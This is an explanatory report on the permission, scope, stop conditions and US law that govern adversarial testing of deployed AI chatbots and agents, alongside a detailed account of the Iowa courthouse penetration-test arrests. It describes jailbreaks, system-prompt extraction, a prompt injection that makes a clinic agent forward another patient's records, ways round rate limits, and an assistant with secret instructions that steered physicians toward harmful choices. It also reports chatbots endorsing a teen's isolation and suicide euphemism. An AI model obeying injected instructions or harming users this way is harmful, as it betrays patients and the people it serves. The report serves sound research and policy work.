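# Rules of Engagement for Adversarial Testing of Deployed AI Systems

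## What testing a live AI system involves, and why it needs permission

Adversarial testing, also known as red-teaming, means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its weaknesses. AI developers test their own models this way before release. Outside researchers also test products that the public already uses, sometimes without asking permission. The written terms of a test are its rules of engagement: who permits it, what the testers may attack and how, when they must stop, and whom they tell. Computer security testers have long worked under such terms, but AI testers often have none.

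In a small test reported in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed in turn as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten publicly available chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. The teenagers were a depressed girl of 15 who had stopped leaving her bedroom, a boy of 16 in a manic episode, and a boy of 14 in trouble with the law. Each asked every chatbot to back two bad ideas. Clark pressed for a clear stance and counted only explicit support, which the chatbots gave in 19 of 60 cases. Nine of the ten approved of the girl's plan to speak to no human being for a month. Three endorsed her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", a euphemism for suicide that they may not have detected. None backed the manic boy's idea of trying cocaine.

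Clark chose the chatbots and wrote the scenarios, so 32% is not an estimate of how chatbots behave in general. The finding was still worth having, but quite a few people could object to how Clark got it.

The companies running the chatbots could object. Four of the ten services asked new users to affirm that they were 18 or older, and Clark then told those same chatbots that the user was 14, 15 or 16. The developer of the underlying model could also object, and may be a different company. One of the ten, Life Coach Robin, was a customized version of ChatGPT, and two more were characters on the role-playing platform Character AI. Other users could be affected if a service learns from its conversations. On a service backed by clinicians, a fictional suicidal girl could take up the time of a nurse whom a real patient needed. A prosecutor could ask whether Clark had authorization, meaning permission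 from someone with the legal power to give it. Clark's paper mentions neither authorization nor any complaint. Most of these objections look weak when the test is a few dozen conversations of 15 to 30 minutes, but they would look much stronger if it involved thousands of automated conversations or a chatbot that could renew a prescription.

Ethics review does not settle whether testers need permission. Clark needed no approval from an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, because the study had no human participants. The board at Boston Children's Hospital exempted a similar study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, for the same reason. That is a fair reading of the rules, which exist to protect research subjects. They don't require a board to consider the company, its other users or the nurse, because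 none of them are research subjects.

Sometimes a test reaches bystanders. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and published two blog posts and two fake research papers about it to see whether chatbots would filter it out. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the disease as real, sometimes to users who had asked only about discolored eyelids. Some scientists cited the fake papers, although one of the papers stated outright that it was made up. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards now lists the experiment under the title *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

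### Testing before release and testing in use

A deployed system is an AI system that real users rely on now, as opposed to a model that its maker is still testing. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers a product or service that runs on it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

Attacks on such systems often take one of two forms. In a jailbreak, a user's own input gets the model to break its rules. In a prompt injection, someone plants hostile text in a web page, an email or a medical record, and the AI system reads it and follows it as an instruction. Injection matters most for an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a red team for a language model, which looks for a prompt that elicits harmful text, from a red team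 for an agent, which looks for a sequence of inputs that elicits a harmful action. An agent that answers politely while sending private data out through one of its tools passes the text test but fails the action test. If such an attack succeeds while testing an agent in use, it may leak real private data.

Testing before release avoids that problem because there are no real users to hurt, but testers have to imagine how users will behave. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) analyzed more than 17,000 messages to chatbots that teachers had built for their students. One common failure was giving away the answer to an exercise. Of the cases that end users triggered, 92% occurred on chatbots whose instructions already forbade direct answers. The teachers had written the rule but never tried to break it. Teachers testing a chatbot naturally act like cooperative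 students, so they may not see how it responds to students looking for shortcuts until after release.

Both passes and failures can also become outdated as a system changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent that passes at release may fail after a change of model, tools or prompt, and advises developers to turn every attack they discover into an automatic test that each new version must pass. A later review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier versions to young users who state outright that they want to die, though the newer chatbots still have trouble with indirect hints.

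Much of what protects or endangers a user is outside the model, including the filters around it. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreaks against a whole pipeline, with one filter checking what goes into the model and another checking what comes out. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of the filters they tried, so earlier studies of bare models may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice. But each product runs its own filters, which may not include one that catches a given attack, and an outsider who cannot inspect them has to try the attack on the product to find out.

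Warnings to the user are also part of the product. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, has an alert that is meant to direct people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product on 60 written cases, each under 16 sets of circumstances, for a total of 960 responses. The advice was less urgent than it should have been in 52% of the emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves. A test of the model alone would have missed this. Agents with tools and memory are also hard to assess by testing the model alone, because what an agent can do depends on which accounts it can reach and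 what it has stored from earlier sessions.

Testing can also involve the people around the model. Deployers of medical AI can cite the physician who checks its advice as a safeguard. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians an AI assistant with secret instructions to steer them towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

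That experiment used anonymized cases and put no patient at risk, so much of the human workflow can be studied without touching a live service. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes "shadow mode", a halfway stage in which an agent runs on real inputs while the system blocks every action it attempts in the world. Only the deployer can set this up, because only the deployer has the real inputs. Live testing is still needed to examine the particular combination of model, filters, tools, memory and staff that users meet on a given day. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls performance in real-world triage "the litmus test" for AI that diagnoses patients directly.

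### How "red team" came to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colors in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge a plan's assumptions.

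Computer security had adopted the idea by then. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Later teams also tested the locks on buildings and impersonated people to get past staff. Much of this work is penetration testing, in which an organization hires testers to try to break into its computers or premises under a contract that sets how far they may go.

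When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI knew the term "red teaming" except people with a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost the questioning found in its military predecessor. Military red teams asked whether a plan was any good, while AI red teams usually receive a finished model and look for bad outputs. They could ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI at all, or how people would come to over-rely on the product. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams involved from the first idea until the system is retired. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which favors more public red-teaming, concedes that the practice "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

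*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reports a pre-engagement stage, when testers and host agree on terms, and none of the security papers describes an attack on an AI component. The missing stage is weak evidence about practice, because a team can agree on terms and leave them out of its paper. More direct evidence is that the usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, and that researchers often skip the standard steps for reporting what they find. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teams often lack any explicit mechanism of accountability. They propose borrowing security's rules of engagement, which give both sides duties. The host defines the bounds, grants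 legal protection and allows publication after a grace period, and the testers stay within the bounds and report by the agreed route. Proposals for a safe harbor, a promise or legal rule that protects testers who keep to stated conditions, address the same gap.

### Four questions for any test

Whoever writes the rules for a live test has to answer four questions.

1. Who authorizes it? For a chatbot this can take more than one signature. The maker of a character on a role-playing platform cannot speak for the platform, and a hospital cannot speak for the developer whose model it rents.
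2. What is in scope? Scope means the systems, methods, accounts and dates that the permission covers. Ordinary conversation through an ordinary account is one thing, and planting false papers where a chatbot will find them is another.
3. How do the rules limit harm? They need safeguards for bystanders and at least one stop condition, an event agreed in advance that ends or pauses the test. For an invented disease, a chatbot's first mention of it to someone who had not asked would be a sensible one.
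4. Who learns of the findings, and when? The usual answer in security is coordinated disclosure: the tester reports a flaw privately first and publishes after a period for repair. Clark's paper names all ten chatbots and mentions no private warning to their makers.

Researchers disagree about whether security's answers carry over to AI. Some want separate disclosure centers and bug bounties (standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws) for AI. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the ordinary software around it. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from security, but admit that parts of it may not carry over. A chatbot differs from conventional software in at least three ways that matter for the rules.

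A live AI system can refuse a prompt one day and give a dangerous answer to the same prompt the next, so a single run proves little. *AVISE* (2026) criticizes most security testing frameworks for language models for treating each run as an isolated event. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) add in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack's success rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible. Testers therefore have to repeat their tests, which puts more load on a live service, and a developer cannot confirm a fix with one safe reply.

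The flaw may also consist of harmful speech. Clark bypassed no security and took no data, so rules that forbid intrusion and theft would not have applied to those conversations. Judging whether a reply was dangerous requires a clinician.

Finally, one model serves many products, and different developers' models can share a flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched its model. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

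## The Iowa courthouse arrests and the penetration-testing contract

Penetration testers agree with the client on permission, scope, harm and reporting in a contract before work starts. In September 2019, two testers in Iowa went to jail despite having such a contract. The resulting dispute lasted more than six years and was mostly about whether their client had the power to let them in.

### From the contract to the settlement

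Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado cybersecurity firm, to test the courts' computer systems and try to get into their buildings. It had hired the firm for a similar job in 2015. The administration's head of information technology signed the new contract, worth $75,000 according to the Associated Press (2019), on May 28, 2019. The administration asked that nobody warn local police or security guards.

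Coalfire sent Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who carried a letter of authorization signed by three state employees. Testers call this a "get out of jail free" letter. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) recounts that the letter worked at first, when a state trooper found them in the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines, checked their authorization and let them continue. They left a business card on their contact's desk, and he emailed his congratulations in the morning.

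Shortly after midnight on September 11, DeMercurio and Wynn were at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The fullest account of that night is their court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), which argues their side throughout but takes its times from police cameras. They found a door unlocked, closed and locked it, and then got in with a plastic card. They set off the alarm on purpose and waited. The first officer arrived at 12:31. Ten minutes later the testers handed over their letter, and a sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the men who had signed it, who confirmed the job. At 12:54 a deputy told them they were free to go, but they stayed to chat with the officers.

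Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and after less than a minute with them he asked an officer to arrest them. Deputies handcuffed them at 1:04. They spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possession of burglar's tools. At a hearing that morning, a magistrate raised their bond from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the courts had hired the men, and that she would have considered releasing them without bond if she had known.

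The county attorney reduced the charges to trespass on October 29. Coalfire's chief executive, McAndrew (2019), called the situation "completely ridiculous" and refused to count the reduction as a win. On January 30, 2020, Coalfire (2020) announced that the county attorney had dropped the trespass charges. The testers sued the county and the sheriff in July 2021 on claims including false arrest, defamation and malicious prosecution. Iowa Capital Dispatch (2023) reported that the suit moved from Dallas County to Polk County and then to federal court, where a judge ruled that it could not proceed.

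The two sides settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, by the testers' lawyer, Diaz (2026). Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported the same sum in February. The suit ended without a verdict on who could let testers into the building, so the settlement does not confirm that the testers' work was authorized, although they present it as confirmation in their joint statement.

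### What failed

In an email quoted in Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (2019), Leonard objected that the building "belonged to the taxpayers of Dallas County" and that the state had no authority to permit a break-in. The courts had a reasonable counterargument. They held hearings and kept offices there, a judge chaired the committee on courthouse security, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from the public areas of courthouses across the state. But the authority to ban weapons from a courthouse may not include the authority to let outsiders enter it at midnight.

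The Iowa Supreme Court hired the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels to investigate. The Associated Press (2019) reported that October that the firm thought the courts could probably manage security in the areas they oversee, but was unsure about anything outside the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. That uncertainty extends to outside doors, so the testers may have had valid permission to test the courtroom but not to enter the building.

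The letter persuaded six officers that the two men were not burglars, but it could not resolve Leonard's objection, because signing a letter does not give the signers authority they lack. In a later deposition, Leonard gave a different reason for the arrests, saying he had not believed Shirley. But according to the filing, he expressed no such doubt on any of the videos, and the sergeant agreed under oath that the sheriff's whole argument that night was about the state's authority.

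The paperwork was also inconsistent. One part of the rules of engagement limited testing to between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. Another part allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The first officer arrived at 12:31 a.m. in Adel, which was 11:31 p.m. Mountain time. In their own filing, the testers interpret "day and evening" as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., the reverse of the hours in the other clause. Their better argument, made in their joint statement, is that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours.

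The permitted methods were also in dispute. The rules listed lock-picking, and SecureWorld quotes them as allowing "limited physical bypass". Leonard thought that opening a door with a card amounted to forcing it, and that the letter did not permit this. The number of buildings is also unclear. According to the filing, the client asked for tests at three of five sites, but according to the joint statement, it authorized all five. A week after the arrests, Coalfire and the court administration both conceded that they had interpreted the scope differently. *Iowa chief justice apologizes for courthouse break-ins* (Hanson, 2019) reports that state senators criticized administrators for signing the contracts without checking them for inconsistencies.

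Diaz defends the decision not to tell the police as necessary for a valid test, and nobody can measure how police normally respond to an alarm if they are expecting it. But deputies were answering a midnight alarm at a government building on the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, and Senator Tony Bisignano said the operation had endangered both the officers and the testers. The client could have told the sheriff but not the patrol deputies. Leonard would then have raised the ownership problem in a meeting instead of on the courthouse steps. He might also have refused to allow the test, in which case the courts would have had to leave that building out or find someone who could overrule a sheriff. Faegre Baker Daniels found no ill intent and thought the greatest problem was the failure to consider the counties, which provide security for their courthouses.

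### The contract, clause by clause

Two public documents set out what such a contract should contain. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing* (Souppaya, Scarfone and colleagues, 2007) is a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the final version in 2008 as SP 800-115. The guide includes a fill-in template for rules of engagement. Working testers wrote the other document, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, which warns that a firm that skips the pre-engagement stage risks "legal troubles".

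NIST's rules-of-engagement template has spaces for the names of the test team and the client's key staff, and it ends with a signature page for the team leader and a senior manager. But that manager may not control the target. If the contract had also required the client to state that it owned or controlled each target, and to name anyone else with a claim to it, Iowa's administrators would have had to find out who ran the courthouse.

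The targets are usually internet addresses, domain names and accounts, or street addresses when the test is physical. The Execution Standard tells testers to check for themselves that the client owns each address before they attack it, because a wrong address could lead them to break into another organization's computers. Exclusions need the same precision. Security Current reports that Coalfire's rules put the third and fourth floors of one courthouse out of scope but let the testers show that they could have reached them.

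The contract lists the permitted methods for each target and how intensively testers may use them. Coalfire's testers were allowed to pick locks, follow staff through doors and plug in their own devices. The security firm Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* permits trying common passwords across many accounts, but at most once per account per hour. Faster guessing could lock employees out. Testers normally need a separate agreement to flood a system until it fails, if the client allows such attacks at all.

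The time window needs dates, hours and a time zone. NIST's template suggests that evenings may suit tests of a working system, since fewer people are using it then. That makes more sense for a server than for a courthouse, where people are much more likely to mistake a stranger for a burglar at night than during the day.

Emergency contacts are the people whom the testers, or anyone who catches them, can call at any hour. Shirley answered the phone in the middle of the night, so Iowa's letter met that requirement. But the Execution Standard also says that the organization being attacked may not be the one that hired the testers, and the Iowa letter listed only state employees. A contract can also require the client to send someone in person. Leonard testified that he didn't believe Shirley because Shirley would not come to the jail, but Shirley denies that anyone asked.

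NIST's template also calls for stop conditions and a procedure for resuming the test. Common stop conditions are a crash or signs that a real attacker has got in. The alarm in Adel was not a stop condition, because the testers wanted to see what response it would bring. If the rules had required them to end the test and leave once police verified the letter, they would have left at 12:54, before the sheriff arrived. An objection from whoever runs the site should also stop a test, even if the testers believe the objection is wrong.

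Testers gather what a thief would want, including a list of weaknesses, so the contract sets out how they store, send and destroy this data. For sensitive records such as medical files, the Execution Standard advises testers to prove that they could have opened the files, but not to read or copy them.

An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. The client typically agrees not to blame the testers for a crash that happens while they are following the rules. This settles who pays, but it doesn't bind a prosecutor, and individual testers face any criminal charges even when the contract is between two organizations. Diaz says the testers could not sue the Iowa Judicial Branch because the legislature had given it immunity, and complains that the branch "lawyered up" and distanced itself from them after the arrests. Testers working for a public body would do well to ask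 beforehand which of its promises they could enforce, and to get a written commitment that it will vouch for them to police and prosecutors.

Finally, the contract specifies who receives the report and when. The *Rules of Engagement Template* of RMA Security, a small testing firm, has a blank for how many business days after testing ends the report is due. The report normally goes only to the client, who decides what to fix. DeMercurio and Wynn complain that Iowa ignored the weaknesses they reported because it was busy calming the political controversy.

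### Systems that belong to someone else

A client can authorize testing only of what it controls. Leonard conceded in the deposition that the courts were a "rent-free tenant" of the county's building, and many organizations similarly use computers that belong to someone else. Suppose a clinic keeps its booking system on a cloud host's machines. The clinic can let testers attack its own settings, passwords and data, but the host owns the machines, which may also hold other customers' data. Neither the host nor those customers signed the clinic's contract with the testers, so the clinic cannot waive their rights. If the testers break through from the clinic's account into the host's own systems, the clinic's authorization will give them little protection, and they may have committed a crime under American hacking law.

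The Execution Standard therefore tells testers that a client cannot give permission for its providers, so a cloud host must give its own and supply a security contact. It also advises them to find out which country the servers are in, since the law may differ there. Large hosts such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft publish standing policies that let customers test their own accounts within limits. RMA Security's template fits these policies because it identifies cloud targets by the client's account numbers. A careful contract also requires testers who find a way out of the client's accounts to stop there and report it. Chatbots that run on a rented model raise the same ownership problem.

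### How tight the scope should be

On October 10, 2019, the Iowa Supreme Court responded to the arrests by banning testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. Raccoon Valley Radio reported that every information security contract would have to undergo a legal review and state precisely what it permitted and prohibited, and that sheriffs would have a say in infiltration tests.

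A tightly defined scope keeps people safe. An officer who meets a stranger in a dark building has seconds to decide what to do, and a test may crash a system that somebody needs. A tight scope also gives testers legal certainty because they can point to the line that allows what they did, whereas DeMercurio and Wynn had to argue about the meaning of "evening".

But real attackers don't keep to a scope. A week after the arrests, Coalfire (2019) noted that criminals use every technique, "fair or foul", and that clients hire firms like Coalfire to do the same. The two testers argue in their joint statement that Iowa's restrictions "create blind spots". They now work for a company that sells this kind of testing, so they have an interest in saying so, but their experience in Adel supports the claim. They found a courthouse door unlocked around midnight, and testers allowed in only during business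 hours would be unlikely to discover that.

Much of this disagreement goes away if a scope can be both broad and precise. Iowa's demand for precise terms addressed the confusion over hours and methods, and its demand for the sheriffs' input addressed the question of whose building it was. The ban on night entry went further than either problem required. A contract signed by both the sheriff and the court administrator could have allowed entry at 1 a.m. Central time, by lock-pick or card, through named doors. The risk of a frightened deputy would remain, and the people who would answer the alarm should help decide whether testing the doors is worth that risk.

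## American hacking and copyright law applied to prompts

Most outsiders who test a chatbot have no contract with its owner beyond the terms of service they accepted, which often forbid the tests they want to run. Whether breaking those terms is also a crime depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law of 1986. A section of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks may also apply. Congress wrote both laws long before anyone could bypass a computer's safeguards with a prompt.

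### What the hacking law forbids

The provision that matters most to testers makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and obtain information by doing so. It covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. A stranger who guesses a password acts without authorization. Exceeding authorized access is harder to interpret. It means using permitted access to obtain information that one is not entitled "so to obtain", and the Supreme Court had to decide what "so" refers to.

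Victims can also sue, but only if the conduct involved one of a short list of harms. Most plaintiffs rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count, so a company might reach that sum by paying engineers to find out what a tester did. In 2021 the Supreme Court associated loss with technological harm such as corrupted files, so embarrassment over a published transcript probably doesn't qualify.

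The list also includes actual or potential interference with someone's medical examination, diagnosis, treatment or care, with no minimum financial loss. A tester who disrupts a clinical chatbot that patients are using could face a suit even if the hospital lost very little money. The hospital would still have to prove that the tester's access was unauthorized.

### Van Buren and the gate

Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, searched a law-enforcement database for a license plate in exchange for money. He logged in with valid credentials (Ellis, *High Court Gets It Right*, 2021). Prosecutors argued that he could use the database only for police work, so the paid search exceeded his authorized access. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three (Congressional Research Service, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021).

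Much of the dispute was over the word "so". The government argued that Van Buren was not entitled "so" to obtain the record because his department's rules forbade obtaining it for that purpose. According to Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, the majority took the word to refer to the access he already had. If his login let him call up the record for a good reason, he was entitled to obtain it that way even for a bad one.

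Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same applies to each area inside it, such as a file, folder or database. The law punishes people for entering areas that are closed to them, but not for misusing areas they are allowed to enter.

The majority also warned that the government's theory would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*. Under that theory, guilt could also depend on whether an employer phrased a rule as a limit on use or on access. The government replied that its charging policy would restrain prosecutors, but the Court was not persuaded.

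In *Van Buren*, the Court did not decide what counts as a gate. A password does, but the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says it is still uncertain whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter also count. Its author, who uses and teaches such research methods, expects courts to read the metaphor narrowly and is less worried than some colleagues. Testers who rely on that prediction are taking a risk.

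### Breaking a website's terms

A year before *Van Buren*, a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., ruled on terms of service in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether the algorithms of hiring websites discriminated by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. The terms of sites such as LinkedIn and Monster forbid giving false information, which the study required. To protect real users, the researchers planned to state in every fake profile and posting that it was not real.

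Wilson had funding and approval from an institutional review board, but neither protected him from prosecution. Mislove testified that the risk to his students worried him greatly. The government said nobody had a credible reason to fear prosecution, and pointed to guidance that discouraged such cases. But John Lynch, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, conceded under questioning that a prosecution on similar facts was not impossible. The judge thought non-binding policies did not remove the threat, and let the researchers' challenge go ahead.

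The judge then held that the Act "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites". Otherwise, each website could define crimes through its terms of service. Because the planned research was not a crime under the Act, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

This helps a study like Clark's, which relied on invented teenagers, but only to a limited extent. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the researchers' own lawyers, calls the ruling "just one judge's opinion". ZwillGen (2020), a law firm, adds that the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia. DisputeSoft points out that a company can still sue over a breach of its terms, even if the breach is not criminal.

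### Three attacks on a chatbot

It is settled that a person who breaks through a password to read someone else's files commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that a person who uses open access for a bad reason does not violate the Act. It is less clear how the Act applies to attacks on chatbots, because the attacker may only send messages.

A tester who types a jailbreak into their own account seems unlikely to violate the Act. The tester has a valid login and the chat box accepts whatever they type, so they have access, and under Van Buren their purpose is irrelevant. The model's reply may be dangerous, or even illegal in itself, as an image of child abuse would be, but the tester has not entered a closed part of the system to get it. The tester's position is weaker after a ban. Someone who signs up again under another name can argue that the service is open to everybody,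 but the company can argue that it had revoked that person's access.

Companies may still call adversarial prompting hacking. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, using ChatGPT's reproductions of its articles as evidence. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit and claimed that the Times had paid someone to hack its products. It described a very large number of attempts with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The Times replied that it had used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI did not describe a stolen password or a closed database, so under the gate test the conduct looks much more like a breach of contract than a break-in. But OpenAI had a strong interest in discrediting the evidence, and a researcher who publishes embarrassing results could easily face the same accusation. Careful testing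 of a chatbot requires repeating a prompt many times, and a company can make that look sinister.

Extracting hidden instructions is harder to classify. Most products built on a language model start each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model that the user never sees. Testers can sometimes get the model to reveal it. The company could compare the system prompt to a file in a locked folder, with the model's training to keep it secret as the lock. The tester could answer that users have access to the model, and that the model produced the text in reply to an ordinary message. The training is also an odd lock, because it works only some of the time. The tester seems to have the better argument, but neither Van Buren nor Sandvig resolves the question. If the instructions contain a password and the tester uses it to open a database, the law is much clearer and is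 against the tester.

Of these attacks, a prompt injection that reaches another user's data is the most dangerous for both the tester and the victim. Suppose a clinic's AI agent reads incoming messages, and a tester sends one with an instruction to forward another patient's records. Those records are in an area closed to the tester. A court would probably not accept the defense that the agent fetched them with permissions it really had, because the tester used the agent to obtain what the tester's own account could not. If the injected instruction changes or deletes records, the tester may also face the part of the Act that punishes people who send commands that intentionally damage a computer.

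A tester can reduce this risk by opening two accounts, filling one with invented data and attacking it from the other, so that any leak should expose only the invented data. The terms of service may still forbid the attempt, and the agent may behave unexpectedly, so it is better to get the company's permission as well.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, the tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The tester must use the results primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer or more secure. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner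 is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

The policy also covers the kind of conduct at issue in Sandvig. Creating fictional accounts on a hiring website, or breaking an access restriction that exists only in the terms of service, is not enough for a federal charge. The department wants to focus on people who had no authorization at all, or who knowingly accessed parts of a computer that were closed to them. Its example is a person with access to one email account who reads other users' emails. A successful prompt injection closely resembles this, although a tester who stopped at once and reported the flaw might still qualify as a good-faith researcher.

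Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring any charge under the Act. This requirement is a safeguard, but it is only a promise about how the government will use its discretion. The policy's own terms bar anyone from enforcing it in court. The department could also replace the policy, as it did the 2014 version.

The Justice Department's revised charging policy does not bind anyone outside the department. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the revision does not affect civil liability under the Act, and Ahn and Contarino (2022) give researchers the same warning in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*. A company can still sue unless it has promised not to, as some now do. States also have their own criminal laws and prosecutors. A county attorney pursued DeMercurio and Wynn in Iowa, and a federal charging policy would not have stopped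 that. A tester whose target is in Britain also has to consider Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

The phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" may be the biggest problem for AI testers. If a chatbot tells a patient with a medical emergency to wait until morning, the patient could die, but nobody has broken into anything. The same is true of a hiring tool that prefers men. The policy mentions the safety of users, which a dangerous medical answer plainly threatens, but only in the condition about how the tester uses the results. The condition about what the tester is looking for mentions only security. HackerOne, a bug bounty company, had asked the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

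These testers probably don't need the policy if they only talk to a medical chatbot through an open account, because that probably isn't a crime. If they go further to find out why the chatbot gives dangerous advice, they may need the policy but not qualify for it.

### The copyright ruling

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, generally forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Programs can be copyrighted too, so the section can apply to researchers who break a digital lock to study software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on lawfully acquired devices or with the permission of the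 system's owner or operator.

In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, and several academics asked for a broader one covering "trustworthiness" research, including work on discriminatory, infringing or otherwise harmful outputs. Lynch, who had testified in Sandvig, wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that the exemption would apply to any disc player with AI in it.

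IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the refusal of the exemption on October 25. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably infringed no copyright. But the Register concluded that an exemption would not help, because companies control their own servers and can suspend a researcher's account whatever copyright law permits. The Register also thought that the researchers' methods probably did not violate section 1201.

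One of those methods was opening a new account after a ban. A password check is an access control, and hacking it could violate the section. But a banned researcher who signs up again and enters a valid new password has not bypassed the check. Most federal trial courts that have considered unauthorized use of valid credentials agree. The Register added that this was not an approval of the conduct.

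Getting around rate limits, which cap how many messages a user may send in a given time, also appeared to fall outside the section, because a user who reaches the limit only has to wait and does not need anything like a key. Software that slows down when it receives an error message is complying with the limit. Some researchers instead rotate their internet addresses, and on the limited evidence available, the Register did not think this was circumvention either.

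The Register reached the same conclusion about jailbreak prompts. A chatbot's guardrails may include filters, a system prompt and training that discourages harmful replies. None of these requires a key, and in ordinary use they let through an almost endless variety of prompts. The system processes a jailbreak the same way as any other prompt. The Register applied similar reasoning to fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, because even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

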